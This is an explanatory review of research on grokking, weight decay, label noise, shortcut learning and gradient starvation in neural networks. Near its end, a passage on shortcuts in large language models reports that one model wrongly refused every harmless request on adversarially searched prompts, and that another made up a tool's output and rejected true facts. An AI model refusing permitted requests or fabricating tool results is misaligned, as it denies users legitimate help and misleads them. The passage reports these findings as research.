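Learning-rate schedules can slow the removal considerably. Decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also weakens the decay. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps, with a starting learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, and a circuit falls out of use halfway through. If the learning rate stays constant, the circuit's weights end at 22% of their size at the halfway point. If it falls linearly to zero over the whole run, they end at 69%. If the run were ten times as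 long, still with a linear fall to zero, they would end at about 2%.

The estimate also ignores gradients, which can either preserve the old circuit or help erase it. If the new solution uses some of the same weights, the gradient holds them in place. A muted circuit also gets a gradient whenever its output isn't exactly cancelled, although the circuit and the part that cancels it can shrink together. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so even a tiny, noisy gradient can move a weight by a full-sized step. These steps keep the weights from shrinking to zero, but they may also scramble the old pattern sooner than decay would.

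In Truong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, the squared weights shrank at about 24% of the rate that weight decay alone would produce. The figure was 21% in a simple network without attention, and 37% and 18% in two kinds of two-layer transformer. At the 24% rate, the norm takes about 2,900 steps to halve instead of 693. These measurements cover all the weights, including those the network still uses, so they don't show how fast the table fades.

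### Drifting towards smaller weights

Two theoretical papers give similar accounts of what weight decay does after memorization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) studies training with very small steps and very weak decay. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, it drifts slowly through weights that fit the data equally well, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that after memorization, a network trained with squared error stays close to the set of weights with zero training loss while decay moves it along that set.

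Musat's simplest example is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1) and reach roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. The model then fits the example by doubling the second number and ignoring the first. Any weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it equally well. Over a few hundred more steps, weight decay moves the weights along that line to about (1, 1), where their norm is smallest and the model adds correctly.

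In the example, weight decay never removes the first solution completely, but it soon makes what remains too small to matter. The training example affects only the sum of the two weights, so only decay acts on their difference, which starts at 2 and shrinks by a constant factor at each step. After the difference has halved ten times, the weights are about 0.999 and 1.001.

In a larger network the drift could also stop early. It follows the steepest way down from the network's current weights, so it can end at a solution that no small change improves, even if a solution with a lower norm exists. If removing part of a table would first require larger weights, that part could stay. The proofs also don't apply directly to the softmax loss used in most grokking experiments, because that loss approaches zero without ever reaching it.

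*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides some experimental support by comparing ways of updating the weights. Ordinary gradients led to grokking on modular addition. Several alternatives fitted the training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs, including feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights. The two outcomes differed in how much weight remained in directions where small changes leave the training outputs unchanged, with no overlap across nine configurations of three seeds each. With ordinary gradients, decay can remove this weight, but an update rule that doesn't follow the gradient of the loss can keep putting it back.

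### Why predictions of the delay disagree

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay also drives the construction of the general solution, and they do not attribute the delay to removal. Decay prevents the network from fitting its training targets exactly, even when every answer is right. The remaining error is relatively largest in the patterns the network represents poorly, and this error keeps the relevant features growing. Too much decay stops this growth or prevents the network from fitting the training data at all.

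Tian (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer networks in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. At first, the output layer memorizes the answers using the hidden layer's random features. After that, the hidden layer receives a useful gradient only because of weight decay, and when decay is weak, the gradient is proportional to the decay strength. On addition modulo 71, Tian's networks grokked with a decay strength of 0.0002 but not without decay.

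In Tian's account, the hidden units that supported the table go on to learn the general features, so training overwrites the table instead of shrinking it away. In the networks Merrill and colleagues studied, by contrast, a few previously inactive units took over. Shrinking can leave a faint copy of the old pattern, while overwriting may leave nothing recognizable.

The theories often agree on timing even when they disagree about the mechanism. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derived an earlier form of the delay formula, in which the delay under plain gradient descent is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Pracher and colleagues predict the same dependence. They trained networks on addition modulo 23 at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the onset of generalization followed the prediction.

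However, Pracher and colleagues point out that models with fixed features, such as linear regression with weight decay, produce the same pattern. So the timing alone can't show whether a network is learning new features, let alone what happens to its old table.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that the time to generalize depends less strongly on weight decay. Kataria fitted a single formula to 297 networks that grokked, in which this time was proportional to η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Halving λ would then lengthen the time to generalize by 56%, rather than the 100% expected if the two were inversely proportional. Doubling the share of the data used for training made grokking about four times as fast, which fits the idea that memorizing more data requires larger weights.

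The studies may disagree partly because Kataria measures time from the start of training, while Truong and colleagues measure it from memorization. Kataria's formula also explains only 73% of the variation. He proposes that the memorized solution is stable below a decay strength of about 1, but just under 60% of his networks grokked at 0.1. The chance of grokking within 150,000 steps seems to fall as decay weakens, rather than stop at a strict boundary.

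Even the rate at which the weights shrink is uncertain. The norm-separation paper reports a fitted rate of 1.41 times ηλ under AdamW. The later study by the same group, which gave the 24% figure, implies a rate of about 0.48 times ηλ for the squared norm, roughly a third as fast.

In a third paper from the group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm at chosen values throughout training. The networks grokked at every value in the main range, but they took exponentially longer at higher ones. In a simple two-layer network, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time. The experiment described earlier, in which networks failed to grok, had frozen the norm at more than twice its value at grokking, so those runs may have ended too soon. If so, weight decay can shorten the wait by lowering the norm,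 but a network can replace its table without the total norm falling.

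## Can memorization and a general rule stay side by side?

In the grokking experiments described so far, the training labels were correct, so a network that had learned the rule no longer needed its memorized table. If some labels are wrong, the network still needs memorized entries to fit them. For example, if the training data for the sums network includes 3 + 4 = 11, the rule gives 7, so only a memorized entry can produce 11, and removing that entry raises the training loss.

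A memorized table can therefore last for two reasons. It may be useful because it lowers the loss on exceptions that the rule gets wrong. (Theorem D.4 doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that all circuits give the same scores on the training examples.) Or it may be idle, meaning that the network no longer depends on it but training hasn't removed it. Only an idle table would show that training fails to erase its earlier stages.

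### Learning a rule from partly wrong answers

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. In their main case, they trained on half of the 9,409 pairs and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones, which made about 1,600 answers wrong. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and nearly 100% on unseen pairs. They call this coexistence.

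To find out which neurons did which job, they measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. In the general solution, a neuron's weights form a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Weights that store individual examples have no such pattern. If f_k is the strength of frequency k in a set of weights, the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σ f_k⁴ / (Σ f_k²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one frequency contributes, 1/3 if three contribute equally, and about 0.01 if all 97 do. Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answers, and Doshi and colleagues averaged the three ratios.

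Under coexistence, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen pairs and on correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic neurons instead, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. Accuracy also dropped sooner on correctly labelled training pairs than on wrongly labelled ones, so the network apparently relied on memory mainly for the wrongly labelled pairs.

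The less periodic neurons did more than memorize, though. In networks with little or no weight decay, they also help cancel small unwanted terms that the waves add to the scores. Removing these neurons can change the loss even when accuracy stays the same.

### Rule and memory in the same neurons

The division between neurons may be less clean in other networks. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. With that much noise, the networks fitted the wrong labels and often failed on unseen pairs, as if they had never learned the rule.

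Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron's weights, keeping only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered networks got nearly all unseen pairs right, even at 80% noise. The discarded part, run as its own network, still reproduced many of the wrong labels. In this case, the networks had learned the general rule, but memorized exceptions masked it.

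The network could learn addition even though 80% of its training labels were wrong, because the errors were random. The correct sum accounted for 20% of the labels, while each particular error, such as being off by one, accounted for only about 0.7%.

The filter imposes a wave on every neuron, but it doesn't seem to have created the rule. The exact solution also requires the phases of the two input waves to add up to the phase of the output wave. The trained neurons roughly met this requirement, even though the filter doesn't enforce it.

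Removing whole neurons improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but far less than filtering the full network did. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by their inverse participation ratio, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept the top-ranked ones. In wide networks, they could find two groups with no neurons in common, one that worked best on unseen pairs and another that was enough to reproduce the wrong labels. Even so, part of the rule was outside the first group, in neurons that also stored exceptions.

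The two studies used different activation functions and losses, and Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 epochs instead of 2,000 steps, so it's unclear which difference matters. A small test on a transformer also gave mixed results. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

Coexistence doesn't seem to depend on a particular optimizer. Liu and Lu found it with Adam, AdamW and Muon, a newer method for updating weight matrices. Plain gradient descent was much slower. With it, the network generalized noticeably in only one of the settings they tried, and test accuracy in that setting was still rising after 200,000 epochs.

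With all of these methods, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. Liu and Lu saw a similar pattern in a network that learned handwritten digits with 5% of the labels wrong. After one epoch, it matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. Guessing would match about 10%, so the network had memorized hardly any of the wrong labels. After the next epoch, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones.

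The network's design also limits what it can memorize. When Liu and Lu forced a network to treat its two inputs identically, it couldn't store one wrong answer for 3 + 4 and a different one for 4 + 3, and memorization and the general rule no longer coexisted. They coexisted again when Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong answer.

### What weight decay does to the exceptions

Weight decay can remove even a useful memory if the pressure to shrink the weights outweighs how much the memory reduces the loss. In the main case, Doshi and colleagues raised the decay strength from 0 to 20 and saw four outcomes. They found a fifth, which they call memorization, when the training set was too small or contained too many wrong labels.

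| Phase | Decay strength in the main case | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Response to the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 0 | At least 90% | At least 90% | Reproduces them |
| Partial inversion | 5 | 70% to 90% | At least 90% | Reproduces some, corrects others |
| Full inversion | 15 | Below 70% | At least 90% | Corrects nearly all |
| Forgetting | 20 | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Loses the rule too |
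| Memorization | Other settings | At least 90% | Below 90% | Reproduces them |

"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. A network that follows the rule on every pair matches only about 65% of these training labels, because the other 35% are wrong.

Removing the exceptions took a lot of decay. With a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 15 shrinks every weight by 15% at each step. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where the table had become redundant, decay shrank the weights by 0.1% per step. The networks and losses differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that useful memories resist decay much more than redundant ones.

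Under regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and unseen pairs. Later, its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65% as it stopped reproducing the wrong labels. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the removal of memorization shows up in training accuracy.

Under partial inversion, the network kept some memorized wrong labels that no longer determined its answers. When Doshi and colleagues removed the periodic neurons, which implement the general rule, the network reproduced more of the wrong labels than before, so the rule had been overriding these memories. The memories still reduced the training loss, because raising a wrong label's score lowers the loss on that example even if another answer scores higher.

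Under full inversion, removing the periodic neurons restored very little memorization. But on corrupted examples, the network's scores still had a small second peak at the wrong label, so weight decay had not removed all traces of the memorized exceptions.

Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, both convert memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. The general rule needs about 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons has room for about ten neurons per frequency and can lose a few without losing the rule, while memorized entries have fewer spare neurons.

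The evidence for conversion is that networks trained with more weight decay or dropout ended up with fewer low-ratio neurons and more high-ratio ones. Because this compares separately trained networks, it doesn't show individual neurons changing function, though the late drop in training accuracy makes conversion plausible. In transformers and three-layer networks, only weight decay produced full inversion, while dropout mostly prevented the networks from learning the data at all.

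At a decay strength of 20, the network first learned the rule and corrected the wrong labels, then lost the rule as its weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this forgetting only with optimizers such as Adam, and only in networks whose neurons square their input or apply a similar function. ReLU networks, whose neurons pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, didn't forget the rule in this way.

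### Turning memorizing neurons down

Batch normalization can stop a network from reproducing wrong labels without removing the neurons that memorized them. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread across a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned factor. If that factor is close to zero, the neuron hardly affects the answer.

Doshi and colleagues tested this with 65% of the pairs in the training set and 20% of the labels wrong. The distribution of inverse participation ratios was nearly the same with and without batch normalization, so the memorizing neurons remained. But with batch normalization, the network learned smaller scaling factors for them than for the periodic neurons. The low-ratio neurons remained even under full inversion, when the network no longer reproduced the wrong labels.

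This is a clear case of a muted circuit, and the only experiment here that shows memorizing neurons surviving after losing almost all their influence. The runs used Adam, apparently without weight decay, so there was little to push the weights whose output was multiplied by a small factor towards zero.

The muted neurons may still have lowered the training loss slightly or helped cancel the unwanted terms in the scores. Doshi and colleagues also didn't raise the factors again to see whether the wrong answers came back, a test that would have shown how much of the original memory was intact.

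The networks trained on small random batches, which also helped suppress the exceptions. Smaller batches led to more correction even without normalization. Three-layer networks with batch normalization showed no inversion and kept both the rule and the exceptions. Their learned factors still tracked periodicity near the output, but not in the layer next to the input. In the two-layer networks, layer normalization, which rescales across neurons for one example at a time, produced no comparable muting.

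### Facts that the rule still uses

Some memories remain useful because the general solution depends on them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included many conclusions that combined two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964.

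By about step 14,000, the model had memorized the single facts and the training conclusions, but its accuracy on unseen conclusions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training.

Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up Michelle, and the upper layers use that result to look up her birth year. When grokking began, Michelle could already be read from activity in the middle of the network, but replacing that activity hardly affected the answer. The effect grew as the upper layers learned to look up the birth year. The general solution therefore seems to have built on an existing lookup instead of replacing it.

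To combine facts, the model also needed a second copy of some of them in its upper layers. Wang and colleagues included some facts in training only individually, never in examples that combined facts. The model memorized these facts but still couldn't combine them after 2 million steps, apparently because nothing in training required it to copy them to the upper layers. When the upper and lower halves shared weights, the model slowly learned to combine these facts too.

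The memorized conclusions are more likely to be idle memories, since the finished model can work them out from the facts. Wang and colleagues argue that training should favour the two-step circuit because it stores less. With 7.2 training conclusions per fact, memorizing everything requires storing 8.2 items per fact, while the two-step circuit requires at most two.

However, they didn't test whether the direct associations were still in the weights. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would halve an unused weight in about 69,300 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, the weight would halve about ten times in 700,000 steps, which would be enough to remove the old associations.

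### When generalization later collapses

A network can also lose accuracy on unseen examples long after it has grokked. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* first reported this in 2025, for networks trained without weight decay on their original dataset.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin extended their earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A decay strength of 0.01 nearly prevented the fall.

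They also saw average test accuracy fall from 97% to 68% in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They overstate these results by describing them as a return to chance, since guessing would get about 10% of the digits right and less than 1% of the sums.

The rule's three waves were the strongest in the transformer's weights for the input numbers before grokking, at its peak and after the collapse. Their share of the total squared strength fell from 89% at the peak to 12% after the collapse, so other patterns now made up most of the total. The network's average scores still followed the three waves, more strongly in absolute terms than before. The rule had apparently survived, but something else now outweighed it on many unseen pairs.

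Prakash and Martin's results point to new memorization rather than a return of the old memorized table. Such a return would have been strong evidence that the table had stayed in the network unused. In the digits network, some first-layer weights looked like noise before grokking but formed recognizable digit shapes after the collapse. Both networks also developed a few extremely large weights that had not been there earlier.

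Those large weights may not explain the whole collapse, because the digits network trained with weight decay also developed some but lost little accuracy. Prakash and Martin didn't test whether removing the large weights restored test accuracy, or whether any of the original table was still in the weights.

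## Do shortcuts survive once the network can learn the intended feature?

Unlike a memorized table, a shortcut can work on new examples and doesn't need more weight as the training set grows. A classifier that recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them can use the same weights for every photograph, and it gets new photographs right as long as most waterbirds are on water. Most of the pressures that remove a memorized table therefore have little effect on a shortcut, and weight decay may even favour it.

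### Simple features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions before complex ones, or instead of them. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured it by asking how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. (A linear classifier adds up weighted input values and compares the total with a threshold.) Their measure is

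I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where F is the network's prediction, L is the linear classifier's prediction and Y is the label. I(F; Y) is how much F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is how much F adds for someone who already knows L.

In one task, the network sorted small photographs into two groups, each made up of five categories. When it first matched the linear classifier's performance, that classifier accounted for 80% of its success. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The linear classifier's contribution then levelled off and didn't shrink, while training continued until the network made no training errors. The network therefore still correctly classified the photographs that its early, simple solution had got right. However, these runs used no weight decay, and the measure compares only predictions, so it can't show whether the same weights still produced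 them.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme case. In their artificial data, one feature separated the two classes with a single threshold. For each of the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest one. Scrambling all the banded features had no effect on the predictions, while scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 banded features and one simple one. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

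The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. Test accuracy stayed near 95%, but training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%. The networks had apparently memorized most of the exceptions without learning a complex feature that would have classified them correctly.

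### How one feature starves another

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how an early feature can block a later one. (The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).) With two classes, let the margin m be the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The logistic loss on an example is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

and its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). By the chain rule, the example's gradient for any weight w is

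−1/(1 + e^m) · ∂m/∂w

The size of the first factor, 1/(1 + e^m), is the example's pull. It is the same for every weight in the network, and it falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Pull |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

An example's pull on the weights depends on its margin, regardless of which feature produced that margin. If a shortcut raises the margin from 0 to 5, the example pulls about 75 times less on the weights that could learn the intended feature.

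Suppose a linear model is trained on examples that each contain two features, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. If both weights start at zero, the strong feature's weight grows three times as fast as the weak one's. Because the strong feature is also three times as large, it always contributes nine times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the strong feature supplies 4.5 of it and the weak one 0.5, and learning has almost stopped. If the two features point to different answers on a new example, the model gives the answer that matches the strong one.

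Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation similarly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens with two features in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. They also show it in an ordinary small network, which ignored one of its two inputs when they shifted the training points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam didn't change this.

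To remedy this, they penalise the size of the network's scores instead of the usual penalty target, its weights, so a feature gains no advantage from needing less weight. They tested this on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and reversed the relation between colour and label in the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the score penalty.

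However, both networks scored 9.4% on coloured images with the digits removed, so both were still using the colour shortcut. The network trained with the penalty was much less confident in its answers on these images, which is why the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

### Why starvation does not prevent grokking

A network that has memorized its training set also fits every example with a large margin, and each example contributes only a small gradient. But in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the circuit that generalizes kept growing for thousands of epochs after memorization.

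Weight decay explains much of the difference. As decay shrinks the weights, the margins fall and some of the pull returns, which favours whichever solution can rebuild the margins most cheaply. In grokking that is the general circuit, but when the early solution is a shortcut, it is usually the shortcut. (The rounding failure described by Prieto and colleagues is starvation at its most extreme, with a pull of exactly zero.)

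More data doesn't weaken a shortcut either, unless it includes examples on which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut gives such an example a margin of −5, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.993, about 148 times that for an example at +5.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated how much the gradient towards the intended feature shrinks once a network has made the best use of a shortcut. If the shortcut is right on a share p of the examples, the gradient falls to 4p(1 − p) of what it would be without the shortcut, which is 36% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

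The shortcut slows learning but doesn't have to stop it. Even with p at 0.99, their networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. These networks received fresh examples at every step, so they couldn't memorize the exceptions the way the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

### Finding both features in one network

A network can learn the intended feature and still base its answers on the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They froze every layer of a trained network except the last, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

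Their best-known test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, land or water. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. It rose on all four of their main datasets, at some cost to average accuracy:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
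|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer could only reweight existing features, so the networks must already have contained much of what they needed to recognize the birds. However, all these networks had been pretrained on large general datasets, and the Waterbirds network may have learned about birds then, before it saw the misleading backgrounds.

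Another experiment avoided that problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recognize the harder image almost as well as a network trained on it alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, the original networks got every conflicting image wrong. A new last layer still did well if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. The network failed to learn the intended feature well when there were no counterexamples and that feature was sufficiently harder to learn than the digit.

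On Waterbirds, the network's scores for a composite image were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background shown separately, so it was using both features at once. Retraining the last layer on new data reduces the background's influence but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The result is close to a muted circuit, though it comes from the researchers' intervention.

Qiu and colleagues looked at individual neurons in networks trained on strings of +1s and −1s. The intended feature was the product of ten values, and the shortcut was the product of four others. When the two agreed 90% of the time, some neurons learned the shortcut early and kept responding to those four values until the end of training. Other neurons, which had at first focused on neither feature, gradually learned the intended one. As in the network that Merrill and colleagues studied, the old and new solutions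 used different neurons, but here the old neurons stayed active.

The shortcut did fade when it was unreliable. At about 60% agreement, the weights of the shortcut neurons shrank as the network learned the intended feature, and the shortcut became harder to read from the network's activity.

### Why the shortcut is worth keeping

Qiu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple loss formula. Let G be the margin that the intended feature contributes and S the margin that the shortcut adds when it is right and subtracts when it is wrong. The average loss is then proportional to

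p · ln(1 + e^(−(G + S))) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^(−(G − S)))

Before the network has learned the intended feature, G is 0 and the best value of S is ln(p/(1 − p)). When p is 0.9, the best S starts at 2.20 and falls to 1.57 at G = 1 and 1.11 at G = 5. Qiu and colleagues write that the best S goes to zero as G grows without limit, but their formula gives a limit of half the starting value, which is 1.10 in this case. When p is 0.6, the best S starts at 0.41 and falls towards 0.20.

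The shortcut stays useful because the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network gets every answer right. A shortcut that is right nine times out of ten makes the network more confident on most examples. In this way it resembles the useful memories in networks trained on wrong labels more than an unused lookup table. Its survival doesn't show that training fails to erase old solutions, because erasing this one would raise the loss.

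Weight decay can remove a shortcut completely only if the penalty on the shortcut is too large for what it adds. Circuit efficiency gives a rough test. Suppose that the penalty on each circuit is proportional to its output, as Varma and colleagues' theory implies for two-layer circuits. Strengthening a very weak shortcut a little helps on a share p of the examples and hurts equally on the rest, so it is 2p − 1 times as useful as strengthening the intended feature by the same amount. Decay therefore removes the shortcut completely only if its penalty per unit of output is more than 2p − 1 times the intended feature's. That limit is 80% when p is 0.9 and 20% when p is 0.6, so a shortcut with half the intended feature's penalty per unit of output would survive in the first case and disappear in the second.

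If the shortcut is always right and also needs smaller weights, the same theory predicts that weight decay removes the intended feature. In experiments, too, weight decay offered little protection against shortcuts. Shah and colleagues searched over decay strengths and other training settings, and their networks still relied on the 95% feature. Qiu and colleagues found that strong shortcuts persisted when they added regularization to the loss.

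### Early features take up more room

If usefulness alone determined which features survive, it shouldn't matter which one the network learned first. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the effect of order in networks that had to report two features through separate outputs. The networks needed both features, so neither could serve as a shortcut for the other. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

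The networks learned both features perfectly, but the easy one took up far more of the representation (the pattern of activity across a layer's units). Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature's share as the fraction of the variation in activity that they could predict from the feature's value. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, and grew most while they were learning the hard feature.

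Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy feature, so the finished representation depended on the order of learning. The easy feature still took up more of the representation, partly because a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, rather than just whether their sum was odd, training on the hard feature first closed the gap. *Representation biases* (2025), a later discussion of these results, also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference.

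The direction of the bias varies. In one image task, networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

A feature's large share of the representation is also poor evidence that the network depends mainly on that feature. Here both features determined their own outputs equally well, and shifting the network's activity along either feature's direction changed the answers for that feature but not for the other. Yet a plot of the two main directions of variation showed only the easy feature. A researcher looking for remnants of early learning could easily overestimate how much an old feature still matters, or overlook the newer one.

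### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Larger models trained on more data still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on such patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but reduced their overall performance. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in the training text cause language models to make confident errors, which persist as models scale up.

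In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts in leading language models from late 2025. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their search program kept rewriting its prompts to provoke a chosen kind of failure, so its failure rates are a poor estimate of those in ordinary use. On the final prompts, Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused all the harmless requests, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 refused 1%. But Opus gave unnecessary code in 32% of cases, compared with 28% for Haiku, so greater capability didn't help with every shortcut.

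The causes are easier to trace in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers released its training data. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions used LaTeX, a typesetting code, against 0.07% in the others. About 65% of that dataset's answers used a software tool that Tülu 3 couldn't use. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model wrote code for the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got more answers wrong. The model learned this habit in supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers, and kept it through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Their other tests suggest that such later training can weaken or strengthen a shortcut.

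These shortcuts came from fine-tuning, late in the models' training, so they show only that shortcuts can persist through one further stage, not from the start. Changing the data did reduce them. Tülu 3's training set included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model learned to reject true premises too, denying, for instance, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer false-premise questions, or with added true-premise ones, the models rejected true facts less often.

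## Do later stages of learning replace earlier ones or build on them?

A shortcut can leave little gradient for learning the intended feature because both raise the margin on the same examples. Networks also learn things that don't interfere with each other, and a later stage of training can then leave what was learned earlier unchanged.

### A network in which learning only adds

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved one such case exactly. Their network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, so each layer only multiplies and adds. They trained it by gradient descent on squared error, using very small steps.

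They split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the training data link the two. Let a be the strength that the network has given the pattern so far, which is the product of the pattern's weight in the first layer and its weight in the second. If those two weights start out equal, then

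τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is training time and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

with a₀ the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, and both are tiny. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s.

Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001:

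| Training time (in units of τ) | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

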